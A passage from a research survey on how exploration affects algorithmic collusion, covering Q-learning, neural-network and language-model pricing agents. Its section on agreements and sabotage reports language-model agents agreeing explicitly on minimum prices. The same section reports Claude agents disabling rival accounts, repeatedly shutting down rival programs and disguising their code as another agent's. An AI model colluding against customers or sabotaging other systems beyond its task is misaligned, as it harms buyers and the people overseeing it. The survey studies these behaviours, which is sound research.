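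Unlike the original simulations, the audit's main runs had a fixed length and restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs without restarts, under the original stopping rule. A single undercut was still unprofitable in all five pairs, while the best plan gained 10.4 percent on average. The original procedure seems to reduce the profit that sellers miss without eliminating it, but five pairs are a very small sample. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their conclusions to Q-learners that use tables, in this market and at this discount factor.

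The two-price simulations suggest that more thorough exploration can turn some spurious collusion into genuine collusion. Calvano and colleagues' results support this, since both sellers played best replies more often when exploration faded slowly. The same algorithm may therefore produce either kind of collusion, depending on how long it explores.

### Sellers with neural networks

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied a more modern method, soft actor-critic, in the same market. Each seller has one neural network that estimates the value of different prices and another that chooses among them. A single observation changes the estimates for many similar prices. The seller also learns how much to randomise in each situation, so it can explore more where its estimates are uncertain.

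Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each, or about six years if sellers change their prices every hour. The collusion index, based on profits, averaged about 0.3 at the end, below the roughly 0.4 that random pricing would have produced. When Frick forced sellers to undercut for one period, the cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases. In those cases, the rival typically punished the cut for one period, and then the two prices rose together. When the cut was profitable, the gain was usually only hundredths of a percent.

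Neither figure is strong evidence of deterrence. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, 41 percent of forced cuts were unprofitable. A seller that already charges the Nash price has nothing to gain by undercutting, so a cut can be unprofitable without any punishment. The gains look small partly because Frick averages them over 100 periods. A seller that gained 20 percent for one period and faced no punishment would show an average gain of 0.2 percent.

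Frick also repeated the unprofitable cuts for five periods, and 83 percent of them remained unprofitable. This is a harder test than a single cut, but unlike the audit, Frick did not calculate the best plan against each rival.

Another neural-network method, proximal policy optimisation, reached an index above 0.8 in about 5,000 periods. According to Frick, sellers using this method charged high prices whatever their rivals did. Faster learning can therefore raise prices sooner without sellers learning to punish undercutting.

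### Trading algorithms

Algorithms that trade assets can also restrain competition. In Tran and Yu's market, two traders know an asset's value v, and its price rises in proportion to total orders. A trader that orders x units earns (v − price) × x, so both earn more if both order less. Other people's random orders, known as noise, also move the price.

Tran and Yu report that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two reasons Q-learning traders hold back in such a market. When there is little noise, the traders punish anyone who orders more. When there is a lot of noise, they hold back because of a bias in how they learn.

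The bias resembles the mistake of the bandit player in the first section, who gave up on the better arm after one bad result. If random orders push the price up by n, a trader that orders x units loses nx. Profits therefore vary more on large orders than on small ones, and a few unlucky results can make large orders look bad. The trader then stops placing them, so it never corrects its estimate.

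Tran and Yu tested such traders. In the noisier market, the traders moved 86 percent of the way from the Nash outcome to the cartel outcome. When Tran and Yu forced one trader to order more, it profited and the other did not react. Traders designed to maximize only current profit, which later punishment could not deter, traded even less aggressively. Synchronous updating removed the learning bias. In the market with little noise, the other trader responded to the forced deviation by trading more aggressively, but not enough to make the deviation unprofitable. These tests support learning bias more clearly than punishment as the explanation for the traders' restraint.

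### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

If collusion is genuine, a single price cut should be unprofitable, and the rival should respond by lowering its own price. But both can also be true of sellers that have overlooked a better plan. A stronger test is whether a seller could earn more by switching to any other plan. For sellers that use tables, researchers can calculate this exactly, as the audit did. Repeating the calculation for many pairs of sellers under the original stopping rule, with exploration fading at different speeds, would be especially informative. As exploration becomes more thorough, the gain from switching to the best plan should shrink toward zero in either case, but prices should stay high if they depend on threats and fall if they depend on untested price cuts.

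Exact calculation is much harder for neural networks, which can respond differently to any combination of prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes retraining one algorithm on its own. Researchers could restart one seller's exploration while keeping its rival's strategy fixed. If the seller learns to undercut and earns more, the rival's response was not enough to deter it. If the seller tries many ways of undercutting and still returns to the high price, the rival's response probably does deter undercutting. This second result would be less conclusive, because the retrained seller might also stop exploring too soon.

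## How much exploration do competing agents choose for themselves?

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers set the exploration rate and usually gave every agent the same one. But a firm that uses a pricing algorithm can choose its own rate, and natural selection can shape how much an animal explores. Choosing how much to explore then becomes a strategic game, because the best rate for one agent depends on the rates its rivals use.

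### Choosing a rate for a Q-learner

*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) studies a game with two stages. First, two players each choose an exploration rate ε between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. Then an ε-greedy Q-learner without memory plays for each of them forever, exploring at the chosen rate. The players care only about their long-run average payoff, so what the algorithms earn while still learning does not count.

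The theory covers symmetric games whose actions can be ranked from least to most cooperative. When both players choose the same action, they earn more if that action is more cooperative, and a player always earns more when the other cooperates more. But when both choose the least cooperative action, a player that switches alone earns less. The money game from the first section fits this description, as do some auctions and price competition between sellers of different products. The algorithms start with random estimates within the range that a period of exploration would produce.

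The proof depends on what happens to an algorithm that never explores. Suppose A never explores and B does, in the money game with g = 1.8 and, to keep the numbers simple, a discount factor of 0. Mutual defection pays each player 2.00, and defecting never earns less than that, so A's estimate for defecting can't fall below 2.00. Sooner or later B will defect many times in a row. Whenever A cooperates during such a run, it earns 1.80, and a long enough run takes its estimate for cooperating below 2.00. From then on A always defects, because it would have to explore to cooperate again.

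B also learns to defect, but it still cooperates at random in a fraction ε/2 of periods. If B's ε is 0.1, B earns 1.99 on average and A earns 2.09.

If neither algorithm explores, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. Suppose both rate cooperating highest, but below the 3.60 that each earns when both cooperate. Each then earns more than its estimate, so the estimate rises and both cooperate forever. Other starting estimates lead to permanent defection. But neither algorithm can average less than 2.00 in the long run, because if cooperating kept earning less than that, the algorithm would eventually rate it below defecting and switch. Averaged over all starting estimates, both algorithms therefore earn more than 2.00.

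So a player that chooses a rate of zero gets more than the Nash payoff, whatever rate the other player chooses. In equilibrium no player can gain by changing its rate, so both players must get more than the Nash payoff in every equilibrium. It is always an equilibrium for neither player to explore, because a player that began to explore would end up with less than 2.00.

The theorem does not establish how much more than the Nash payoff the players earn, and the gain could be tiny. If the players can also choose their algorithms' starting estimates, there is one exception, an equilibrium in which both algorithms defect in every period and the players earn exactly the Nash payoff.

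### Why both players explore too much

Conjeaud used simulations to look for other equilibria. In a price competition much like that of Calvano and colleagues, each seller could use 15 prices and 40 exploration rates. Conjeaud simulated every pair of rates 50 times, for 2 million periods each time, and counted only the profits from the last 1,000 periods. Besides the equilibrium without exploration, Conjeaud found one in which both sellers explored at the same rate. That rate was higher than the one that maximised their joint profit. When sellers responded to each other's rates, they generally moved toward this second equilibrium.

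The money game helps explain why. At low exploration rates, the algorithms can keep returning to cooperation through spontaneous coupling. The table shows each player's earnings per period when g is 1.8 and both explore at a rate of 0.1.

| What the algorithms currently favour | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour cooperating | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| A favours defecting, B favours cooperating | 3.70 | 1.90 |
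| Both favour defecting | 2.08 | 2.08 |

Suppose A raises its rate to 0.3. While both algorithms favour cooperating, A's additional random defections increase its payoff from 3.52 to 3.54 and reduce B's from 3.52 to 3.34. They also let A learn sooner that defecting gives a higher payoff. For a while, A favours defecting while B still favours cooperating. In simulations with g = 1.7, these one-sided phases nearly always benefited the player that explored more, and they lasted longer when that player's rate was higher.

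However, more exploration by either player shortens the phases in which both cooperate, and at very high exploration rates these phases never occur. This limits how far a player will raise its rate, but each player considers only its own share of the loss. Both therefore explore more than is best for them jointly and lose some of the gains from cooperation.

The problem gets worse with more players. When g was 1.8, the average equilibrium exploration rate for two players was 0.079. If all players had to keep that rate, payoffs fell as the group grew, but they fell much further when players could choose their own rates. In a large group, one player's exploration has less effect on overall cooperation, so each player has less reason to keep it low.

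The two-player simulations of the money game lasted 100,000 periods, which may be too short to show the long-run average the theory describes. In Xu and Zhao's much longer runs, cooperation sometimes broke down after lasting a long time. If cooperation eventually broke down at every positive exploration rate, exploring would only cost a player money, and the only equilibrium left would be the one without exploration.

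### When profits count during learning

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) count the profits from every period, including when the algorithms are still learning. Each of two designers chooses a learning rate, an exploration rate of up to 0.5 and a discount factor for a Q-learner that can see its rival's last price. Each designer has 1,000 combinations to choose from, which makes a million possible pairs, and Carissimo and colleagues simulate every pair for 40,000 rounds.

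In this market, the sellers offer identical products at whole-number prices from 0 to 6, and production costs nothing. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and the number of units it sells is 6 minus its price. If both charge 3, they split the sales and each earns 4.50, but a seller that cuts its price to 2 earns 8.

In the only equilibrium, both designers chose the same settings, and prices fluctuated only slightly above the competitive level. Every pair of settings that produced highly collusive prices gave the two algorithms different settings, and at least one designer could have earned more by changing its own. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that such prices require the designers to coordinate, and that this coordination should count as explicit collusion.

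This is consistent with Conjeaud's theorem that equilibrium payoffs are above the Nash level, but it suggests that the difference may be small in practice. We can't tell from these two studies how much of the contrast comes from counting profits during learning, because undercutting is also far more tempting in the market with identical products.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studies firms that train their pricing algorithms in advance. Each firm chooses a trained pricing policy and a rule for adapting it to a new rival. When two Q-learning firms had equal production costs, at least one equilibrium was collusive. Collusion was weaker when the firms had fewer rounds to adapt or started with pessimistic estimates, and much weaker when their costs differed. So even if firms choose their algorithms independently, how much they collude may depend on how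 similar they are.

### Two foragers and a distant reward

In *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) study how foraging animals choose an exploration rate. Two foragers live on a line of sites numbered from 0 to d. Both start at site 0, where a forager earns 1 per step. At site d, which neither has discovered yet, a forager earns R per step. The sites in between are empty. If both foragers are at the same reward, they split it equally.

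At each step, a forager explores with probability ε by moving to a random neighbouring site. Otherwise it moves toward the best reward it has found so far, or stays there if it has already reached it. Its exploration rate never changes, so a forager with a high rate finds the far reward sooner but keeps wandering away from it.

For a single forager, the best exploration rate is zero unless R exceeds a critical value, which increases with distance. At the critical value, the best rate jumps from zero to a clearly positive number. A little exploration is worse than none because the forager gives up some of the near reward and hardly ever reaches site d.

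With two foragers, there are three kinds of equilibrium. Both stay at the near reward if R is no more than half the critical value for a single forager. The threshold is halved because two foragers who stay split the near reward equally, which makes leaving more attractive. If R is somewhat higher, one forager explores and the other stays, and if R is higher still, both explore.

At the border between these last two cases, both kinds of equilibrium exist. Wolfe and Plotkin give an example with d = 4, R = 2.1 and a discount factor of 0.9998. In this example, a forager that always had the near reward to itself would earn a discounted total of 5,000. They report the combined payoffs in the table, and the individual payoffs follow from their model. The last row includes a signal, explained below.

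| Outcome | Exploration rates | Each forager earns about | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 0 and 0 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Both explore | 0.28 and 0.28 | 4,680 | 9,357 |
| One explores, one stays | 0.30 and 0 | 6,390 (explorer), 4,690 (other) | 11,082 |
| Both explore until one signals | 0.36, then 0 for the other | 5,680 | 11,362 |

Both foragers would do better if one of them stayed, but neither has a reason to stop exploring first. A forager that stopped while the other kept exploring at a rate of 0.28 would earn about 4,610 instead of 4,680. It would gain only if the other then raised its rate to 0.30, found the far reward sooner and left the near one free. When foragers adjusted their rates in small steps, both ended up exploring from 83 percent of starting points.

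Wolfe and Plotkin define a strict social dilemma as an equilibrium with a lower combined payoff than some other outcome that is stable against small adjustments. These dilemmas can arise when both foragers stay or when both explore. In either case, the pair would earn more if one stayed and the other explored, because one would always be collecting the near reward and the other would have the far one to itself. If R is large enough, both exploring is also best for the pair, so there is no dilemma.

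In most strict dilemmas, the foragers' interests conflict. For example, if both are exploring and one stops, that one usually earns less than before, even though the pair earns more in total.

Competing foragers can do better if the first to reach the far reward automatically signals this to the other, which then switches to a second exploration rate. In the example, the only equilibrium is for both to explore at a rate of 0.36 until one finds the far reward, after which the other stays at the near reward. Their combined payoff is 21 percent higher than when both keep exploring, and higher than with any pair of fixed rates.

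When both foragers explored, the signal removed 45 to 100 percent of the strict dilemmas where another stable outcome was better for both, depending on the discount factor. It removed only 8 to 29 percent of those where the better outcome would hurt one forager. It can't help when both foragers stay, because neither will find anything to signal. The foragers in this model also can't lie, though they might be tempted to, since a false signal could keep a rival away from the far reward.

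### Firms that learn from their own customers

Unlike a forager, which can keep learning however badly its trials turn out, a firm that experiments on its customers may lose them, and with them the data it needs in order to improve. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studies two firms, such as search engines, that compete on quality rather than price. Users arrive one at a time and each chooses a firm. The chosen firm picks an action, such as a list of search results, and only that firm sees how well it worked. Each firm commits to a learning algorithm in advance and tries to attract as many users as possible.

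Suppose users know both algorithms but not their past results, and always choose the firm they expect to serve them better. One firm is greedy, meaning it always takes the action that looks best given its data. The other does the same for its first nine users but plans to try a different action on its tenth. That trial is worse on average than the greedy choice, so the user who would have received it goes to the greedy firm instead.

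The next user faces the same comparison. The greedy firm now has more data, while its rival has learned nothing and still offers the same trial. Every later user therefore chooses the greedy firm. Aridor and colleagues prove that both firms are greedy in the only equilibrium. This can be bad for users, since a greedy firm can get stuck with a poor action.

The outcome changes if some users choose a firm at random, because they keep giving an exploring firm data. A firm whose algorithm learns sufficiently better than its rival's then eventually attracts all the users who compare the firms. But a firm can beat a rival's good exploring algorithm by using a copy of it that makes some extra greedy choices, even though the copy learns more slowly.

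Aridor and colleagues also simulated 2,000 users who each chose the firm with the better average result among its last 100 users. One firm was greedy, and the other explored using Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Both firms served some users separately before the competition began. The table shows the share of users that the exploring firm won, for three ways in which the quality of the ten possible actions could vary.

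| Early users per firm | Many very good or very bad actions | Quality spread evenly | One good action, nine equally mediocre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 44% | 68% |
| 250 | 72% | 52% | 62% |
| 500 | 75% | 58% | 65% |

Exploring did worst when trials often turned out very badly and the firms had few early users. Users then stopped switching firms after an average of 68 of the 2,000 arrivals, so the exploring firm had little time to benefit from what it had learned. When nine of the ten actions were equally mediocre, a trial was rarely worse than the action it replaced, and the exploring firm won most of the users from the start.

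A firm that enters the market first has more reason to explore, because its users cannot yet go elsewhere. In the setting with many very good or very bad actions, Aridor and colleagues gave one firm a head start of 200 users over a greedy rival. The early firm won 88 percent of later users when it used Thompson sampling and 70 percent when it was greedy. Users overall also did better than when both firms entered at the same time.

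An earlier paper, *Experimentation and learning with networks effects* (Fishman and Gandal, 1994), presents a model in which a firm whose experiment fails can give its rival a head start. Competing firms may therefore learn less than a monopolist would, even when they learn nothing from one another's experiments.

### Price experiments that inform both sellers

In some markets, one firm's experiment also informs its rival. *Experimentation and Learning in a Differentiated-Products Duopoly* (Harrington, 1995) considers two sellers that don't know how readily customers would switch between their products. They find out by comparing the difference in their sales with the difference in their prices.

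Suppose the cheaper of two sellers outsells its rival by s times the price gap, where s is either 1 or 2. If both charge the same price, they sell the same amount whatever s is, so they learn nothing about it. If their prices differ by 0.10, their sales differ by 0.10 when s is 1 and by 0.20 when s is 2. When sales also vary at random, a wider price gap makes it easier to tell which value of s is right. In the simulations by Hansen and colleagues, the sellers' price experiments moved together, so the sellers never had such a gap.

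Harrington finds that when the products are close substitutes, sellers set their prices further apart to learn more. When the products are very different, they set their prices closer together to reveal less. A seller may want to avoid information because its rival will act on it too. For example, if both discovered that customers switched more readily than they had thought, each would be more tempted to undercut the other.

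In *Price Dispersion and Learning in a Dynamic Differentiated Goods Duopoly*, Keller and Rady model two sellers whose customers' views of the products can change over time. The sellers charge the same price when information is worth little to them and deliberately set different prices when it is worth more.

### Too little or too much

We can compare these cases by how a trial affects the other agents. Suppose the explorer gives up c to make a trial and expects to gain b from it, and let e be the trial's combined effect on everyone else. The explorer will make the trial if b is greater than c, but the group benefits if b + e is greater than c. Agents may therefore explore too little for the group when e is positive and too much when it is negative.

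| Case | Who pays for a trial | Who sees the result | Effect on rivals | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential bandit game | The explorer | Everyone | They learn from it and lose nothing | Too little |
| Two foragers with a far reward | The explorer | Only the explorer, unless it signals | They may have to share the far reward | Too much in some cases, too little in others |
| Q-learners in the money game | Mostly the other player, while both favour cooperating | Each player sees only its own payoff | They lose when the explorer defects | Too much in the simulated equilibria with exploration |
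| Firms competing for users | The user, and the firm if users leave | Only the firm | They gain the users who leave | Too little for users when competition is strong |

In the example with d = 4 and R = 2.1, e is large and negative when one forager is already exploring at a rate of 0.28. If the other explores at the same rate instead of staying, it gains about 70 but lowers the first forager's payoff by about 1,650, because the two then often have to share the far reward. If both foragers are staying, e is positive, because a forager that goes exploring leaves more of the near reward for the other.

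Keeping results secret stops rivals from using them for free but may not be enough to make firms explore. The firms in Aridor and colleagues' model never see each other's results, yet they still explore too little because a trial can send users to the rival. Price experiments are hard to place in the table because the information they produce can help or hurt both sellers, depending on how similar their products are.

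Whether agents explore too much also depends on whose interests we count. The sellers in Conjeaud's simulations explore too much for their own joint profit, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. When firms compete for users, one firm's gain in market share is always the other's loss, so users, rather than the firms as a group, are worse off when the firms explore too little.

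## Do language-model agents, which arrive already trained, collude in the same way?

A Q-learner begins with no knowledge of its market and may need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on a price. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can choose a plausible price in the first round. It can do this because its training text includes a great deal about how prices affect sales and how price wars hurt profits.

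When such a model sets prices, a program sends it a text each round, called the prompt, with instructions, a record of past rounds and usually notes the model wrote in the round before. The model replies with a price and new notes. Its internal settings do not change during the game, so anything it learns about the market must come from the record and the notes. It also has no exploration rate, so whether it tries a new price depends on its training, its instructions and what the record shows.

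### High prices within 300 rounds

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners. Each run lasted 300 rounds. The agents saw both sellers' prices for the previous 100 rounds, along with their own sales and profits. They did not know how demand worked, and they could communicate only through their prices.

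Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and to explore many pricing strategies. The first also told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second suggested "possibly risky or aggressive options" for gathering data, and added that undercutting the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Both versions led to prices above the Nash price of 1.47. With the second version, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the Nash price and the monopoly price of 1.92. Prices were substantially higher with the first version, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

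The second version also mentioned undercutting, so the lower prices may not be due to bolder exploration. An auction experiment in the same paper suggests that such hints matter a lot. Two bidders competed for an item worth the same to both. Their instructions always gave the same encouragement to explore, but some added that lower bids mean lower payments, and others that higher bids win more often. Bidders earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value with the first hint and 0.6 percent with the second.

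In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing test with GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-4 and reasons at length before it answers. They used the instructions that had produced the highest prices. Prices averaged 1.79 over 21 runs, but profits were only 43 percent of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level.

Results with GPT-5.2 seem to vary widely from run to run. Tran and Yu ran eight sessions of 100 rounds with the same instructions. Two reached cartel-like prices, one settled above the monopoly price and two settled low. In two others, prices were still falling at the end.

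### What the record of past rounds contributes

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, varied the information given to the model. They started from a set-up much like that of Fish and colleagues, in which two sellers charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price index, as did replacing the full record with a summary, and doing both lowered it further. The index fell to 0.13 when the model also had to choose a probability for each possible price and could revise its choice only every 50 rounds.

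These averages come from five runs each, and individual runs varied a lot, so the effect sizes are rough. Shortening the record did not lower prices as long as it still listed every round. At least 96 percent of the models' notes were about the rival when they had full records and could see the rival's prices, compared with at most 6 percent when they had summaries and the prices were hidden.

Bichler and colleagues also compared language models with exploring algorithms in a market where the seller with the lower price serves every customer. Most of the exploring algorithms ended up near the competitive price, though those that learned only from their own profits often took hundreds of thousands of periods to get there. Upper confidence bound sellers were again an exception, staying near the highest allowed price when they faced each other. Language models with full records also kept prices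 high, and customers got only 15 percent of the gains from trade. In a single run with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, both sellers charged the highest allowed price in almost every round.

A language model can also profit from a rival's exploration. Over 2,000 rounds, a model that saw only summaries of its own results earned 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit against each of four exploring algorithms. It undercut them while they were still trying high prices. This advantage depends on the rival learning slowly. Another algorithm used the observed prices to work out what every price would have earned, and it took 71 percent of the profit in a 300-round game against a model with the full record.

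### Four model families in one market

Competing firms may well use models from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) extended the same market to four sellers and used the cheapest model from each of four families: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee instructed the agents to pursue long-run profit and did not mention exploring. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds.

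Lee ran each of eleven mixes 20 times for 200 rounds. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds, with the collusion index based on profits. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled | Who earned more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 | |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 | |
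| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 | |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 | Claude |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | DeepSeek |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 | DeepSeek |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 | Gemini |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 | Claude |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 | DeepSeek |
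| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 | Claude, narrowly |

Claude and Gemini sustained high prices among themselves. DeepSeek sellers often undercut one another a cent at a time, and half of their runs ended near the Nash price. The negative score for four GPT sellers came from overpricing, not competition. Their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, which left both sellers and customers worse off than under a monopoly.

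Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The index averaged 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across markets with a single model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Which models were mixed mattered more. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, and both mostly stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds. Lee argues that markets with two Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at higher prices. Most of the differences for individual mixes are uncertain because they lose statistical significance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

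When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, the Gemini sellers kept prices up, but the DeepSeek sellers gained more by charging slightly less. The Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and had an index of 0.59, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a similar division between models of different sizes, in which the larger model held the high price and the smaller one followed.

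Lee's ranking may not extend beyond these models. GPT-5 nano almost never settled, while GPT-5.6 Terra held a steady high price in the run by Bichler and colleagues, which used a different market. A model's family name alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will price.

### Do the models punish undercutting?

Fish and colleagues searched GPT-4's written plans for concern about price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes, and had it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

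This is good evidence that the written plans influence prices. But the effect is small compared with the monopoly mark-up of 0.92 over cost, and deleting the other notes may have caused part of it. Fish and colleagues also told some agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken the threat of a future price war. Prices did not fall, and the agents wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

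Agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival had lowered its own, which Fish and colleagues see as consistent with punishment. But Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model they had told to consider only current profit. Punishing a rival doesn't serve that goal, so the pattern may have another cause.

Forcing a price cut is a better test. When Tran and Yu made one GPT-5.2 seller cut its price by 10 percent, the other lowered its own price by just as much. A seller interested only in current profit would have matched only about 37 percent of the cut. GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine models that clearly punished the cut. Some of the others also wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their replies, but did not retaliate.

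Several models' high prices seem to come from habits in how they handle numbers. Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, which should make no difference to a seller that responds to incentives, but the price index changed in six of seven cases. In Lee's market, four of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers stayed at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned about 0.03 per round. Any one seller could have earned 0.49 by cutting its price to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00, but the sellers described this outcome in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

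Lee's sellers also rarely retaliated once prices had settled. After round 30, Gemini and Claude sellers lowered their prices only about one time in five after a rival undercut them, and GPT and DeepSeek sellers about three times in ten. Many of the undercuts were small, so a larger one might have provoked a stronger response. Still, DeepSeek kept gaining from undercutting Gemini, which would not happen if the threat of punishment were holding prices up.

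Like many of the Q-learners, these sellers leave profitable price cuts untried. A language model can stop testing prices after 30 rounds because its record shows a steady profit and its instructions don't require more trials, rather than because an exploration rate fades.

### Agreements and sabotage

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents that had identical costs and separate profit goals. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct communication, they still used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

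Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices alone don't show collusion, since competing sellers of identical products also charge the same price. Anthropic doesn't report the price levels or the number of runs, so we can't compare the result with the other experiments. The explicit agreements are much clearer evidence of collusion, and they didn't depend on trial and error.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program on a shared server. Each copy had to use a different programming language and did not know at first that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents interpreted one another's changes as deliberate interference. They disabled rival accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and some disguised their own code as another agent's.

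Anthropic ran 120 such episodes for each model. Most of those with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled, while 98 percent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Incompatible instructions caused this conflict, not exploration. But the agents made the same mistake as a tit-for-tat player that retaliates against an accident. Many truces came after the agents had explained their goals to one another, which suggests that honest signals can stop such a conflict.

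Communication didn't help in every game. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. This fits the expectation that agents sharing a model will vary little.

### How language models explore

Bandit problems show how a model explores when it has no rivals. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that language models tended to explore too little and often failed to act on information they had. Further reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded actions, made them explore more.

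*When Greedy Wins* (2025) found a drawback to such training. Models trained on bandit problems did about as well as standard algorithms such as the upper confidence bound rule, but often by exploiting more. They were also more likely than models without this training to stop exploring early and do very badly. A model can therefore do well on average even if it explores too little. Both studies are from 2025, so their findings may not apply to the models of late 2026, and neither tested models in a market.

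Exploration can be just as limited in pricing. Bichler and colleagues found that a simple rule predicted how their model revised its prices when it was given only summaries of its own results. The model largely kept its previous choice, moved toward prices that had recently earned well, and tried only a few higher ones.

Raising a model's sampling temperature makes its output more random, but a model that is almost certain what to write will still hardly ever try another price. The setting works much like the temperature in softmax exploration, except that it applies to the choice of each next piece of text, not to prices ranked by estimated profit. All of Lee's agents ran at a temperature of 1, yet the 220 Gemini sellers all opened at the same price, and so did the 220 Claude sellers.

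There is little direct evidence on how temperature affects agents in markets. When Tran and Yu lowered it for pairs of small models they had trained to set prices, the pairs kept their prices high. In an auction, *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) found that a higher temperature weakened the link between the bids of agents that used the same model. These results do not show whether temperature changes how high an ordinary language model sets its prices, and neither Fish and colleagues nor Lee varied temperature in their pricing experiments.

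These studies also don't isolate the effect of telling a model to experiment. Fish and colleagues included that instruction in both versions of their prompt, and Lee's Claude and Gemini sellers reached high prices without it. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a procedure rewrote the agents' instructions over three rounds. The final instructions called for short price experiments, but also for tracking competitors' prices and keeping a stable discount below them. The agents moved toward coordination, and any of these changes could have contributed.

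Random noise doesn't necessarily help customers either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that pricing agents first had to explore to find a reasonable price. The researchers therefore started them close to the Nash price to see whether they would learn to collude from there. They did, and adding noise, if anything, made the collusion worse.

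### Further training in a market

Further reinforcement learning is the only directly tested way to change what pricing models try and learn. Tran and Yu trained small language models in the two-seller market, most with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each situation, they sampled eight sessions and made the model more likely to repeat choices that earned more than the group's average. If the model made the same choice in all eight sessions, it could learn nothing from comparing them.

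What the model learned depended on its training partner:

| Training partner | What the model learned | Two copies of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | To add a fixed mark-up to cost | Charged about the Nash price and ignored price cuts |
| A seller that copied its last price | To keep its price high | Charged slightly more than the monopoly price and ignored price cuts |
| A seller that often undercut it | To match the other seller's price | Usually charged slightly more than the monopoly price and matched price cuts |

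In the second case, each copy could have earned more by undercutting the other. In the third, matching made a 10 percent price cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Smaller cuts were still profitable, so even these pairs were not in equilibrium.

The seller that often undercut would have stopped for ten periods if the model had responded with a costly price war. A price war would have earned the model more than matching the seller's price, but in each training run the model chose one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to undercutting. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to start the price war in 49 of 50 runs when they had 30 times as much experience as the language models, but in only one of 50 when they had the same amount.

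Tran and Yu then supplied the missing exploration themselves. They replaced one in ten of the model's responses to undercutting with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the price war itself. All four models trained this way learned to start price wars. Replacing responses with random prices also worked in two of three runs, but took longer.

More exploration in training can therefore teach a language model to punish, just as slower-fading exploration let more Q-learners reach genuine collusion. But what the models learned did not carry over well to new situations. Three of the four models started price wars mostly in circumstances like those in which Tran and Yu had forced price wars, and when two copies settled at a high price, a 10 percent cut was still profitable. Only the fourth model's copies also started price wars at the high price they had settled on, and every price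 cut Tran and Yu tested against them lost money.

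## Do field data from real markets show the effect?

Researchers can read a simulated algorithm's estimates and force it to change its price, but in a real market they usually see only prices and often have to infer from them which sellers use an algorithm. In October 2026 Lee cited studies of German petrol stations, Amazon sellers and large online retailers as substantial evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice. These studies show that prices can rise, but none of them observed how the algorithms explore. Fixed rules that never experiment can explain much of what they found.

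### German petrol stations

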